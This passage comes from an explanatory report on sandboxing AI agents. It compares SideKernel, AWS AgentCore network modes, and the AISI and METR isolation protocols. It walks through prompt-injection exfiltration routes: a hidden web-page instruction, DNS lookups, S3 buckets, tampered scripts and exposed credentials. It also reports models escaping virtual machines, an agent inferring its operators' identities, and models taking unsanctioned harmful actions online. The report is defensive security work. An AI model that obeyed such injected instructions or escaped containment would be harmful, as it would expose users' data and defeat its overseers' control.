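The agent could also change a script that the developer later runs on the Mac. The script would then run outside the sandbox with the developer's permissions, even though nothing had escaped from the virtual machine. Git lets the developer review changes to the code first, but Git's own settings are usually in the same folder and can make Git run other programs. It would be safer to give the agent a copy of the project and bring back only reviewed changes, but this would give up the convenience SideKernel was built to provide.

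#### Network access and credentials

In SideKernel, a command inside the sandbox turns on a kill switch that blocks all outgoing traffic except to Anthropic's API, which Claude needs in order to work. Turning the switch off requires the user's approval, so a hidden instruction cannot restore internet access unnoticed. The user cannot add other permitted destinations, so an agent that needs one package from the internet must have full access or none. SideKernel also keeps no record of the addresses the agent contacts.

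If the agent starts a web server, SideKernel makes it available to programs on the Mac without requiring the user's approval. This is convenient for testing a website, but Prasakis notes that a malicious agent could use it to expose a harmful service to the Mac.

Claude's credentials stay outside the sandbox unless the user first logs in there, in which case SideKernel moves them to the Mac's password store and deletes the copy inside. The program on the Mac intercepts Claude's requests to Anthropic and adds the credentials before forwarding each request. SideKernel has no equivalent protection for other secrets, such as a database password.

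#### What the 23 tests measured

Prasakis compared SideKernel with other microVM sandboxes that run locally on a Mac and let the user work with a coding agent in a terminal. Five of the 21 other products on his initial list met these criteria, but one, VibeBox, would not run on either of his two machines. The remaining four included microsandbox, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov also tested.

Each of the 23 tests checked whether a product had a built-in way to do something, such as keep an installed package after a restart or open a port while the sandbox was running.

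| Product | File sharing, 9 tests | Networking, 5 tests | Setup, 9 tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes tied for first, but each passed three tests that the other failed. SideKernel's three were pasting an image into Claude, copying text out of it, and using the Mac's existing Claude login. Docker's were listing the domains the sandbox contacted, allowing only chosen destinations, and storing other passwords securely. Docker's three matter much more to somebody worried about losing data.

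The scoring also has a flaw that favours SideKernel's competitors. One file-sharing test is defined as requiring access to an outside file without a command on the host, but three products passed using such a command. If the definition were applied strictly, Docker Sandboxes would score 18 points, and microsandbox and SmolVM 11 each.

None of the tests involved trying to escape from a sandbox or steal data from one. Prasakis wrote the software, chose the tests and scored them himself, and he acknowledges the bias this creates. He also gave every test equal weight, tested only on M1 and M4 Macs with one version of macOS, and had no formal security review. The results show which conveniences each product offers, but the case for SideKernel's security still depends on its design.

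### AgentCore's code interpreter

AgentCore is AWS's collection of services for running agents. Its code interpreter runs programs that an agent writes, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. According to AWS's *Session management*, each session has its own microVM, which AWS destroys when the session ends, clearing its memory. AWS says this guarantees that one user's program cannot access data from another user's session. This claim is reasonable for the machine's own files, but the network mode and the execution role determine what else the program can reach.

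#### Three network modes

The customer chooses one of three modes, described in AWS's *Resource management*:

- **Public:** the program can reach the whole internet.
- **Sandbox:** the program has limited access to AWS services and can read and write data in S3, Amazon's object storage.
- **VPC:** the program joins the customer's virtual private cloud, a private network inside AWS, and can reach databases and other internal services there.

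Sandbox mode allows access to S3 because many customers keep their data there. Files sent directly to the interpreter can be up to 100 MB, while S3 transfers can be up to 5 GB, according to AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter*.

A program in VPC mode has no internet access unless the customer adds it, according to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC*. The customer also sets the security groups, which are firewall rules that determine which internal services the program can contact. Loose rules could let a hostile program reach databases that it could not reach in Sandbox mode.

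#### Credentials inside the machine

The code interpreter has an execution role, as a Lambda MicroVM does. It gets temporary credentials for that role from a metadata service available inside the microVM. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code running in the microVM can read these credentials in any network mode.

This is the opposite of SideKernel's arrangement for Claude. A hostile program that can send data out can pass the credentials to someone outside, who can use them until they expire.

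AWS therefore advises customers to grant only the permissions they intend, and gives an example that allows reading and writing files in a single S3 bucket (a storage area). It also advises giving the role no more permissions than the people who can use the interpreter have. Otherwise, an employee who is not allowed to see the payroll could ask the agent to read it for them.

#### Name lookups in Sandbox mode

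Before connecting to a website, a program normally looks up the site's numerical address through DNS, the internet's directory of names. The lookup can pass through several servers to one run by the owner of the name, so it can carry a little information out of the sandbox, and the answer can carry some back, even if the program never connects to the site.

The security company BeyondTrust found that AgentCore's Sandbox mode blocked ordinary internet connections but still allowed DNS lookups of outside domains. Its researchers used these lookups to control a program in the sandbox from outside and to copy out test files that the execution role could read from S3 (*AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries*, 2026). An attacker would first have to get code into the interpreter, for instance by hiding an instruction in an uploaded spreadsheet.

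The damage depended heavily on the role's permissions. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every S3 bucket in the customer's account and had full access to the secrets stored there. A poisoned spreadsheet could therefore have exposed far more than the session's own data.

AWS originally described Sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced it. AWS installed a fix in November, withdrew it the same month, and in December decided to change the documentation instead. AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected" and that S3 needed name lookups. It recommended VPC mode to customers who wanted complete isolation.

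BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026. AWS closed the route on 15 April, more than seven months after the first report. BeyondTrust has since confirmed that data can no longer leave this way.

#### The same problem in VPC mode

In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, Gebala (2026) reports testing all three modes on 26 April. He also tested VPC mode with a DNS firewall that allowed lookups only for names belonging to AWS.

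| Setting | Connections that worked | Could look up outside names |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Outside sites and AWS | Yes |
| Sandbox | S3 only | No |
| VPC with no internet route | An AWS service with a private connection | Yes |
| VPC with a DNS firewall | An AWS service with a private connection | No |

The mode AWS had recommended for complete isolation still allowed outside DNS lookups, because a VPC's standard DNS service answers them even when the network has no route to the internet. Gebala tested in only one AWS region and did not try to send data out through the lookups. But the lookups stopped when he added a firewall and changed nothing else, which is good evidence that the firewall is needed to block them.

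AWS's automatic compliance check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, fails any custom interpreter in Public or Sandbox mode. Because it checks only the mode, it would pass the VPC in which Gebala could still look up outside names and fail the Sandbox mode in which he could not. A customer needs to test what a program can reach as well as check the setting.

A program in Sandbox mode may still be able to send data out through S3, which stores data for all AWS customers, potentially including the attacker. Gebala suggests, without having tested it, that a program could write data to an attacker's bucket if the execution role allowed it. Limiting the role to the company's own bucket would prevent that, but the role controls only requests made with its own credentials. Customers handling sensitive data should therefore also restrict the network connection to named buckets.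 AWS describes such a policy for S3 connections from a VPC.

### One customer file under four arrangements

Suppose Ana's agent is building a sales dashboard in a microVM, and the project folder contains customers.csv, a list of real customers and their orders. While looking for help with a charting library, the agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to upload that file to a stranger's address, and follows it.

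| Arrangement | Upload to the stranger's address | Another way the file could leave | Useful work prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full internet access | Succeeds | Any outside service | None |
| Allowlist | Fails | A stranger's account on a permitted service | Using unfamiliar sites and services |
| No network | Fails | Program output or the shared folder | Installing packages, fetching live data, publishing code |
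| Credential broker alone | Succeeds | Any outside service | Using tools that need the credential itself |

#### Full internet access

The agent can do everything Ana wants, but the upload also succeeds. The microVM still keeps the program away from the rest of her computer, so it cannot take her family photos or files from another project. It can take only what she put in the microVM, which includes the customer list.

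#### An allowlist

With an allowlist, a program can contact only the listed destinations. Ana allows a package registry, GitHub and the model provider, so the upload to the stranger's address fails. If the list also applies to name lookups, the program cannot send the data through those instead.

But the stranger can have a GitHub account too. A rule that permits all of GitHub does not distinguish Ana's private repository from somebody else's, so the program might be able to put the file somewhere the stranger can read it. The model provider also serves many customers, so the same risk exists there unless something outside the sandbox ensures that every request uses Ana's account.

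Filtering by domain cannot solve this. On its AI blog, AWS describes a method for AgentCore that checks the site's name when a program opens an encrypted connection, but the name does not show which account or file the program is using. AWS calls the method a first layer of defence.

The list also blocks some ordinary work, such as reading documentation on a site that Ana did not think to include, or installing a package that downloads part of itself from an unlisted site. AWS acknowledges on its security blog that allowlists are harder to design for agents, because agents often need outside tools, and advises customers to permit specific addresses instead of broad categories.

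Recording what the agent normally contacts makes it easier to write the list of allowed domains. A sample design in AWS's *Network architecture* can log lookups of unlisted domains without blocking them, then switch to blocking. The customer list would be unprotected during logging, so Ana should use invented data until she turns on blocking. Docker Sandboxes shows the domains a sandbox has contacted and lets the user change the list of allowed domains while the sandbox is running.

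#### No network

With no network connection, the upload fails, as do attempts to use GitHub or name lookups. This suits many data-analysis tasks, since the service can install the usual libraries in advance and put the spreadsheet in the machine at the start. It works less well for the dashboard, because the agent cannot install the charting library, fetch today's orders or publish its code. Ana could install packages in the image beforehand, but she would have to know which ones the agent will need.

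The file can still leave through the program's output. If the agent runs outside the microVM and only sends code into it, a program can print the customer list, and the service returns that output to the model. The agent could then use another tool, such as email or web access, to send the list to the stranger. Cutting the sandbox off from the network does not restrict that tool, so Ana also has to limit where it can send data or approve each message herself.

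SideKernel's kill switch comes close to this arrangement but leaves two similar routes through the Mac. The agent could hide code in the dashboard that sends out the customer list when Ana opens the page in her browser, which has its own internet connection. Or it could change a script in the shared folder that she later runs on the Mac. She can reduce both risks by reviewing the changes and opening the dashboard in a browser without internet access.

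#### A credential broker

A broker keeps a credential outside the machine, as SideKernel does for Claude and Fly.io's connectors do for other services. Suppose the dashboard needs live orders from the company's sales system. Without a broker, the key to that system would be inside the microVM, and the hidden instruction could expose the key as well as the file. The stranger could then download new orders until somebody cancelled the key.

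A broker keeps the key from the stranger. But a broker alone doesn't stop the program from uploading customers.csv to the stranger, because the file is already in the machine and the upload needs no credential from Ana. The program could also send a request for every customer's orders through the broker, which would add the key if its rules allowed the request.

The broker is much more useful when it is the sandbox's only connection. It can then refuse requests to any destination that isn't allowed and check what each request does. Ana might let the agent read last month's orders but not export the whole customer database, or let it publish code only to her own repository. Someone has to write those rules for each service. Tools that need the key themselves, for example to sign their own requests, will not work through a simple broker. SideKernel's broker handles only Claude.

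#### Putting less in the machine

For the dashboard, Ana could combine a short allowlist, filtered name lookups and a broker. She could also replace customers.csv with a file of invented customers in the same format, which is enough for the agent to write and test the code. If the hidden instruction got past the other controls, the stranger would receive only invented names.

That doesn't work when the agent has to analyse real sales, but it seldom needs every column. To find out which region did worst last year, it needs regions, dates and amounts. Ana can remove the customers' names and addresses before the file enters the microVM, although the agent then cannot tell her which customers stopped buying.

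## How the UK AI Security Institute matches isolation to risk

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Some tests require only written answers, while others involve a model trying to break into computers, so one sandbox does not suit them all. On 7 August 2025, AISI released a set of sandboxing tools and a protocol for choosing the right isolation for each test.

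### Tools, host and network

According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the protocol classifies isolation on three axes:

- **Tooling:** which tools the model may use, and whether it can run code at all.
- **Host:** how well the sandbox prevents the model from escaping to the host or damaging it.
- **Network:** which outside systems the model can contact, including the internet.

AISI keeps these axes separate because a test may need freedom on one and tight limits on another. It found that existing sandboxes often didn't allow this. Some, for example, ran Python code securely but gave the agent no access to the internet or files.

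A short code records the level chosen on each axis. Andronchik and Lokhmakov use T0.H2.N2 for their comparison of five products, and explain it as a single operator, an actively hostile guest and no network egress. This explanation describes the levels only loosely, because a hostile guest is an assumption about the code, a ban on egress is a control, and the number of operators has little to do with tools.

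AISI expects the technical leads and the senior staff responsible for the risk to agree on the protections for each test. The protocol does not determine these protections automatically.

The tools work with Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for testing models. Inspect and the model both run outside the sandbox. When the model asks to run a command, Inspect sends the command into the sandbox and collects the output. Code in the sandbox could still attack Inspect through that output, much as a Lambda guest could send malformed replies to the MicroManager. AISI says it is considering how to defend against this.

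One of the three plugins uses Docker to run a test in one or more containers, and another uses Kubernetes to start and stop containers in larger environments. The third uses Proxmox to create full virtual machines for high-risk tests. In August 2025 AISI was mainly worried about agents damaging its systems by accident, but it was also running more tests that asked an agent to escape.

### METR's standard and strict settings

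METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has adopted AISI's sandbox plugins and built its own platform, Hawk, on Inspect. As of December 2026, METR's *Isolation Levels* describes two settings.

| | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Usual boundary | Ordinary container | gVisor or a microVM |
| Privileges | The task decides | The platform removes extra privileges |
| Internet | Off unless the task asks for it | Off unless the person running the tests allows it |

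At the strict setting, Hawk will not start a test if any of the controls is missing. This prevents an operator from believing that a test ran in a microVM when it ran in a container.

Tests that need a graphics processor are an exception, because none of the stronger boundaries can give a program access to one. The operator has to permit an ordinary container for that part of the test. If the test also runs untrusted code, METR suggests compensating by monitoring it more closely, cutting off internet access or using dedicated machines.

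The network setting also has to be checked on each platform. METR warns that its guarantees apply to its Kubernetes set-up, not to Docker or other cloud providers.

### Three tests and the isolation they need

The table applies AISI's three axes to three tests. It is an illustration, not AISI's own recommendation.

| Test | Tools | Host isolation | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | None | No sandbox needed for the answers | None for the model |
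| Coding with trusted packages | Python and a command line | Container, or a microVM on a shared server | None, or one package server |
| Hacking by a skilled model | Everything the test requires | Virtual machine on a separate physical host | Practice targets only |

#### Answering questions

A model that only returns text cannot open a file or start a program on the tester's server. The testing software still needs ordinary security because it processes the text.

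A question such as "write a function that sorts this list" becomes a coding test if the scoring program runs the function. Web search also changes the test, even if it runs on the model provider's servers. METR advises testers to treat such tools as network access because the sandbox's rules do not control them.

#### Coding with trusted packages

When a model fixes a bug in a small program using packages the tester has checked and installed in advance, malicious packages are unlikely, and the main danger is a mistake by the model. A container with limits on memory and disk can handle that risk if the host holds nothing else important.

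If several tests share the host, a microVM or gVisor is a better choice than a container, because a container escape could expose the other tests or let the model alter its own score. The tester may also need to allow downloads from a package server, which creates the allowlist problems described earlier.

#### Hacking by a skilled model

In this test, the tester asks the model to look for weaknesses. The same container is no longer enough, because a skilled model may attack the host kernel. A microVM puts another kernel between the model and the host kernel. A full virtual machine may be necessary if the practice targets include Windows or need virtual hardware that Firecracker lacks, but the extra devices give the model more code to attack.

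A separate physical host is worth using when an escape would otherwise reach other people's work. The host should be on its own network and hold no valuable data or long-lived credentials, and the operator should rebuild it from a clean image after the test.

#### Capability and damage

A tester who approved a container for last year's model needs to reconsider it for this year's, because models are getting better at cyberattacks. In a study by AISI staff that Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Over about 18 months, the average number of steps they completed with the same computing budget rose from 1.7 to 9.8. The best run, with ten times that budget, completed 22 steps. The newest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, and companies have since released stronger ones.

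Anthropic considers both an agent's capability and its "blast radius", the damage it could do if something went wrong. By that second standard, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release in April 2026. Limiting what an agent can reach reduces the potential damage even if its capability stays the same.

AISI's own tests show why strong host isolation is not enough. In one, an agent called OpenClaw had no outside network access except through internal connections to language models. AISI found that the agent, without escaping, still used information in its environment to identify the institute by name, infer the operator's full name, and work out part of the cloud set-up and a timeline of the research. Testers can reduce such leaks by removing names and other identifying details from the sandbox.

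Paubox (2026) reports that models took unsanctioned actions over the internet during AISI's July 2026 tests of their cybersecurity skills. AISI described this as sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people. A stronger virtual machine does not prevent such actions if the model has an internet connection.

### The seven-layer taxonomy

AISI works out how much isolation a given test needs, while the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026, describes what a given product protects. The taxonomy, by a developer who writes as georgebuilds, scores the strength of seven layers from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means no protection, and 1 means a program can ignore the control. At 2, other software enforces the control, and at 3, the kernel enforces it in a way the program cannot undo. A score of 4 means the sandbox does not contain the thing an attacker would target.

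georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* also rates how finely the operator can adjust each control, on a separate scale from 0 to 3. The table shows only the strength scores for E2B, alone and combined with Warden, a tool that restricts an agent's actions.

| Layer | What it covers | E2B | E2B with Warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Separation from the host | 4 | 4 |
| Resources | Use of processor, memory and disk | 4 | 4 |
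| Files | What the agent can read, change or delete | 4 | 4 |
| Network | What it can contact | 2 | 2 |
| Credentials | Whether it can see or steal secrets | 1 | 2 |
| Actions | Whether it can do something destructive | None | 2 |
| Records | Whether anyone can see what it did | 1 | 2 |

AISI's host and network axes correspond roughly to the compute and network layers in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, and its tooling axis overlaps with actions. AST adds separate scores for credentials and records, so a buyer can see that E2B, despite its top score for compute, keeps secrets where the agent can read them. AST also notes that a microVM with perfect compute isolation but no network control would still let secrets out.

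The compute score is based on the type of boundary, so it does not show whether the operator has installed the latest fixes, turned off nested virtualization or protected the processor against side channels. A microVM gets a 4 for its design, although its guest can still attack the VMM and KVM. Self-hosted E2B lacked a Firecracker fix when Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined it, and installing that fix would not change the compute score.

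The rule for combining products has a similar weakness. It takes the higher score at each layer, so a container inside a virtual machine scores no better than the virtual machine alone, even though the container adds a second boundary.

The taxonomy also has rules for deciding whether a product addresses a threat. For data theft, the files, network and credentials layers must each score at least 2. E2B fails on credentials but passes with Warden. That pass is weak evidence of safety, because TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* estimates a score of 2 for the network boundary of the OpenAI sandbox involved in the Hugging Face incident, and that boundary failed.

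The CEO of Coder wrote the TechRadar article. Coder sells development environments for programmers and coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies to compare sandboxes on more than the strength of the virtual machine. The article nevertheless states the taxonomy's limits openly. Nearly all the scores come from product documentation rather than tests. No layer covers the response to an escape, such as cancelling stolen credentials, and the records score doesn't measure how quickly a warning reaches a person.

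Better records can also slow the work down. In METR's most restricted Kata microVMs, each new program has to wait until the system has recorded it. With half a processor, a test loop started about 35 programs a second, one after another, compared with about 410 without the wait.

### Whether a virtual machine is still enough

In August 2026 the security company Trail of Bits reported that a cyber-capable model had escaped an ordinary QEMU virtual machine three times (Dinaburg 2026, *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*). Dinaburg concludes that operators can no longer trust a virtual machine alone to contain such a model and should treat the model like a skilled and persistent human attacker.

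Others put more weight on how the operator sets up the sandbox. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code rates virtual machines "Excellent (with correct setup)" and gives Firecracker and QEMU the same rating. Coder's CEO argues that the real problem is poorly built sandboxes.

Dinaburg's result comes from one development machine with one VMM. In one of the three cases, the host crashed before the model had control, although he had no doubt that more work would have completed the escape. The host's protections against processor leaks were also turned off, but the model could not reliably exploit this. These details limit how far the result applies but don't invalidate it, because he tested two of the obvious remedies himself.

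#### A current host and a smaller VMM

Dinaburg installed the latest updates for his Linux distribution, and the model escaped again. Some fixes had not reached the distribution, partly because nobody had classified the bugs as security problems. He then built the newest QEMU from source with only the features he needed, but the model still escaped with the help of previously unknown flaws.

The host kernel still lacked one published fix in that final attempt, so the experiment did not test a fully updated host. It also did not test Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor or any other VMM designed to be small. A cut-down QEMU is a different program from Firecracker, so its failure is weak evidence of how long Firecracker would withstand attack.

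There is little other evidence on this. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, published in March 2026, introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers. Andronchik and Lokhmakov noted in May that no equivalent benchmark covered gVisor or microVMs. Yibelo's escape from a Firecracker sandbox shows that a small VMM does not protect against a flaw in the host kernel, but a human researcher found that escape.

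#### A second boundary

AISI runs each SandboxEscapeBench container inside a hardened virtual machine. A model that escapes the container is still in the virtual machine and would need another flaw to reach the host. AISI can therefore test escapes without giving the model a direct route to AISI's other systems.

The benefit of using several boundaries depends on how different they are. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking each of two boundaries. If the chances are independent, it has a 1% chance of breaking both, but if one flaw in a shared kernel defeats both, the chance may stay close to 10%.

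Red Hat (2026) describes this problem in OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source sandbox for agents, which filters system calls, limits file access and sends network traffic through a proxy. In Red Hat's test, the proxy stopped an attempt to send out secrets. But these controls all depend on the same kernel, so an attacker who takes it over may be able to bypass them all. Red Hat sells the platform that it recommends adding as an extra layer, but its technical argument is sound.

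Running one virtual machine inside another requires nested virtualization on the physical host, which exposes the KVM code responsible for several of the 2026 flaws. A container inside a virtual machine avoids this exposure. Dinaburg did not test any second boundary, and the sources report no comparable attempt by a cyber-capable model against two different boundaries.

#### A host with nothing to steal

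Dinaburg started the agent on the host, outside the virtual machine, and considered that risk acceptable because the host held nothing particularly important. Using such a host reduces the damage from an escape, provided the host cannot reach more valuable systems, but it does not make an escape less likely.

CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* recommends putting the virtual machine on an isolated network that blocks all outgoing traffic except to approved destinations. For riskier work, it adds separate cloud accounts with their own identities and logs. An agent that escaped the virtual machine could then reach few other systems. CrowdStrike sells security products, and its recommendation does not come from an experiment. Dinaburg did not measure what the model could have reached after escaping, so his result does not show how much such a network would help.

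The host should be disposable as well as empty, because an escaped agent could leave a program on it. Rebuilding the host removes ordinary changes to the disk, but the operator must also keep the clean image and the logs on another machine, where the agent could not have altered them.

Dinaburg's evidence is good enough to rule out relying on a virtual machine alone for the strongest hacking tests. The case is less clear for a public service such as the spreadsheet assistant. Its own model may have little hacking skill, but a malicious user could upload code developed with a much stronger model. The service therefore has to choose its isolation based on the best tools an attacker might have. A laboratory that controls all the code in a test can start with the abilities of the model it is testing.
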